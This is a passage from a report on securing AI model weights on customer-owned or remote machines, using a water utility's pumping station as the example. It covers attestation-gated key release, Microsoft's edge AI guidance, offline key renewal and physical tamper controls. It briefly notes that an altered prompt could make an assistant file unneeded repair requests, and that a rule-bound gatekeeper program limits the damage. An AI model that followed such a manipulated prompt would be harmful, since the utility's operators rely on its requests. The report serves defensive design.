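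4. If everything is in order, it encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

The public key in step 2 prevents an intruder from passing on a clean machine's statement and receiving the model key themselves.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique ran the public demonstration twice. The key server released the key when given the approved digest, but withheld it and returned the reason when given a different one. The server used a manifest it had stored beforehand. If it had accepted whatever manifest the customer's machine supplied, an intruder could have signed one with their own keys, as in the trust-store attack.

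The demonstration provides little evidence of security on real hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that both sides run in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests uses invented certificates and skips the cryptographic check of graphics processors. Passing these tests shows that the program follows its own rules. By its own account, the company OPAQUE has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

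*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies the basic idea on real Intel hardware. The owner of an adapter releases the adapter's key only after checking a signed statement from the hardware. The user independently checks the same machine before sending a question, and either side can stop if its own check fails. But Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel TDX, among other technologies. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature can't show whether the key that produced it is still in the hardware or an attacker has it.

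Siddique notes another limit, unrelated to hardware. If the approved software can export the weights, it can still do so after the check.

Secrecy has little value for the pumping station's open-weight model, because anyone can download the original. Such a scheme would still help the utility, because a station with altered software would get no key and so have no working assistant.

#### Microsoft's advice for machines that customers own

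Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (4 September 2026) applies the same principle more widely. Before releasing weights, passwords or data to a machine, people should ask whether they trust both the machine and the files it will load. They can check the machine through attestation and the files through records of their origin. Microsoft requires both checks because either the machine or the files can be compromised when the other is sound.

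Release is temporary under this scheme. Microsoft describes it as a lease that the machine must renew with fresh evidence, since its software may change after the first check. Changes made on site should show up as differences from the approved state, not become part of it. Keeping a copy of the signing key at the station would defeat that rule, because any local change could then be signed as approved.

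Microsoft also wants to keep passwords away from the model. The model may recommend an action, but a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out and supplies the password only for that action. If the utility later let the assistant file repair requests, this program could allow one type of request, to one address, at most ten times a day. An altered prompt could then cause some unnecessary repair requests but could not expose the password. The post proposes design principles and reports no experiment showing how well they work together.

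### What is left without a connection

Both schemes assume that the machine can regularly reach whoever grants the key. Microsoft acknowledges that disconnected sites can't rely on live revocation or policy updates, and says they have to verify and enforce their rules locally. Operations that are too risky under those conditions should wait until someone can check the machine again. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a machine that fails to renew in time has to stop answering and erase its key. Siddique adds that this needs a suitable clock, and that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

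The renewal interval has the same trade-off as an expiry date. With daily renewal, the pumping station's assistant would stop working one day after each visit.

If the key exists only in memory, a power cut erases it, and the station can't get another until the technician returns. With two power cuts at random times in a 90-day period, the first comes after 30 days on average, so the assistant would be off for about two-thirds of the time. Restarting every morning is otherwise a good way to clear changes from memory, but it would also erase the key, so the assistant would work for less than a day.

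The utility can move the decision about the key closer to the station.

| Who releases the key | After a power cut | When a withdrawn approval takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server at head office | No key without a connection | At the next renewal | Unusable at an air-gapped site |
| Technician's handheld | No key until the next visit | At the next visit | Long interruptions |
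| Second computer at the station | New key within minutes | When someone updates that computer | The same insider may control both |
| The station's own TPM | Key available at once | When someone installs the change | Accepts the old approved software until then |

The TPM is the most practical choice for the pumping station because it still withholds the key from altered software. It can't check whether head office still approves the installed release, so the expiry date has to limit how long an old release stays in use.

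Some designs deliver the key as a file, which suits a site that gets everything on a USB drive. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for small AI processors, each chip has a private key in its fuses that only an isolated part of the chip can use. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then uses the chip's public key to encrypt that random key together with the digest of the approved application. The chip uses the random key only if the application matches the digest. The device in *Amulet* (2025) receives its key through remote attestation, so it needs a connection during set-up. Head office could provide that connection before the machine leaves the building.

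An encrypted key file doesn't prove who made it, because anyone with the chip's public key could prepare one for their own model. *Tessera* encrypts the weights with AES in counter mode, which doesn't detect changes by itself. Flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights. An operator who uses such a scheme still needs the signed manifest to know that the model is the approved one.

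Microsoft recommends physical controls for what software measurements can't detect, and these work the same with or without a network. For the pumping station, that means a locked steel cabinet, a switch that records when someone opens the door, and numbered seals that the technician checks against head office's list. If nobody can explain a broken seal, the utility should assume someone has taken the keys in that machine. The technician then installs a spare PC with new attestation and disk keys, and head office deletes the old attestation key from its handhelds. If the station never held a signing key, the other stations need no change.
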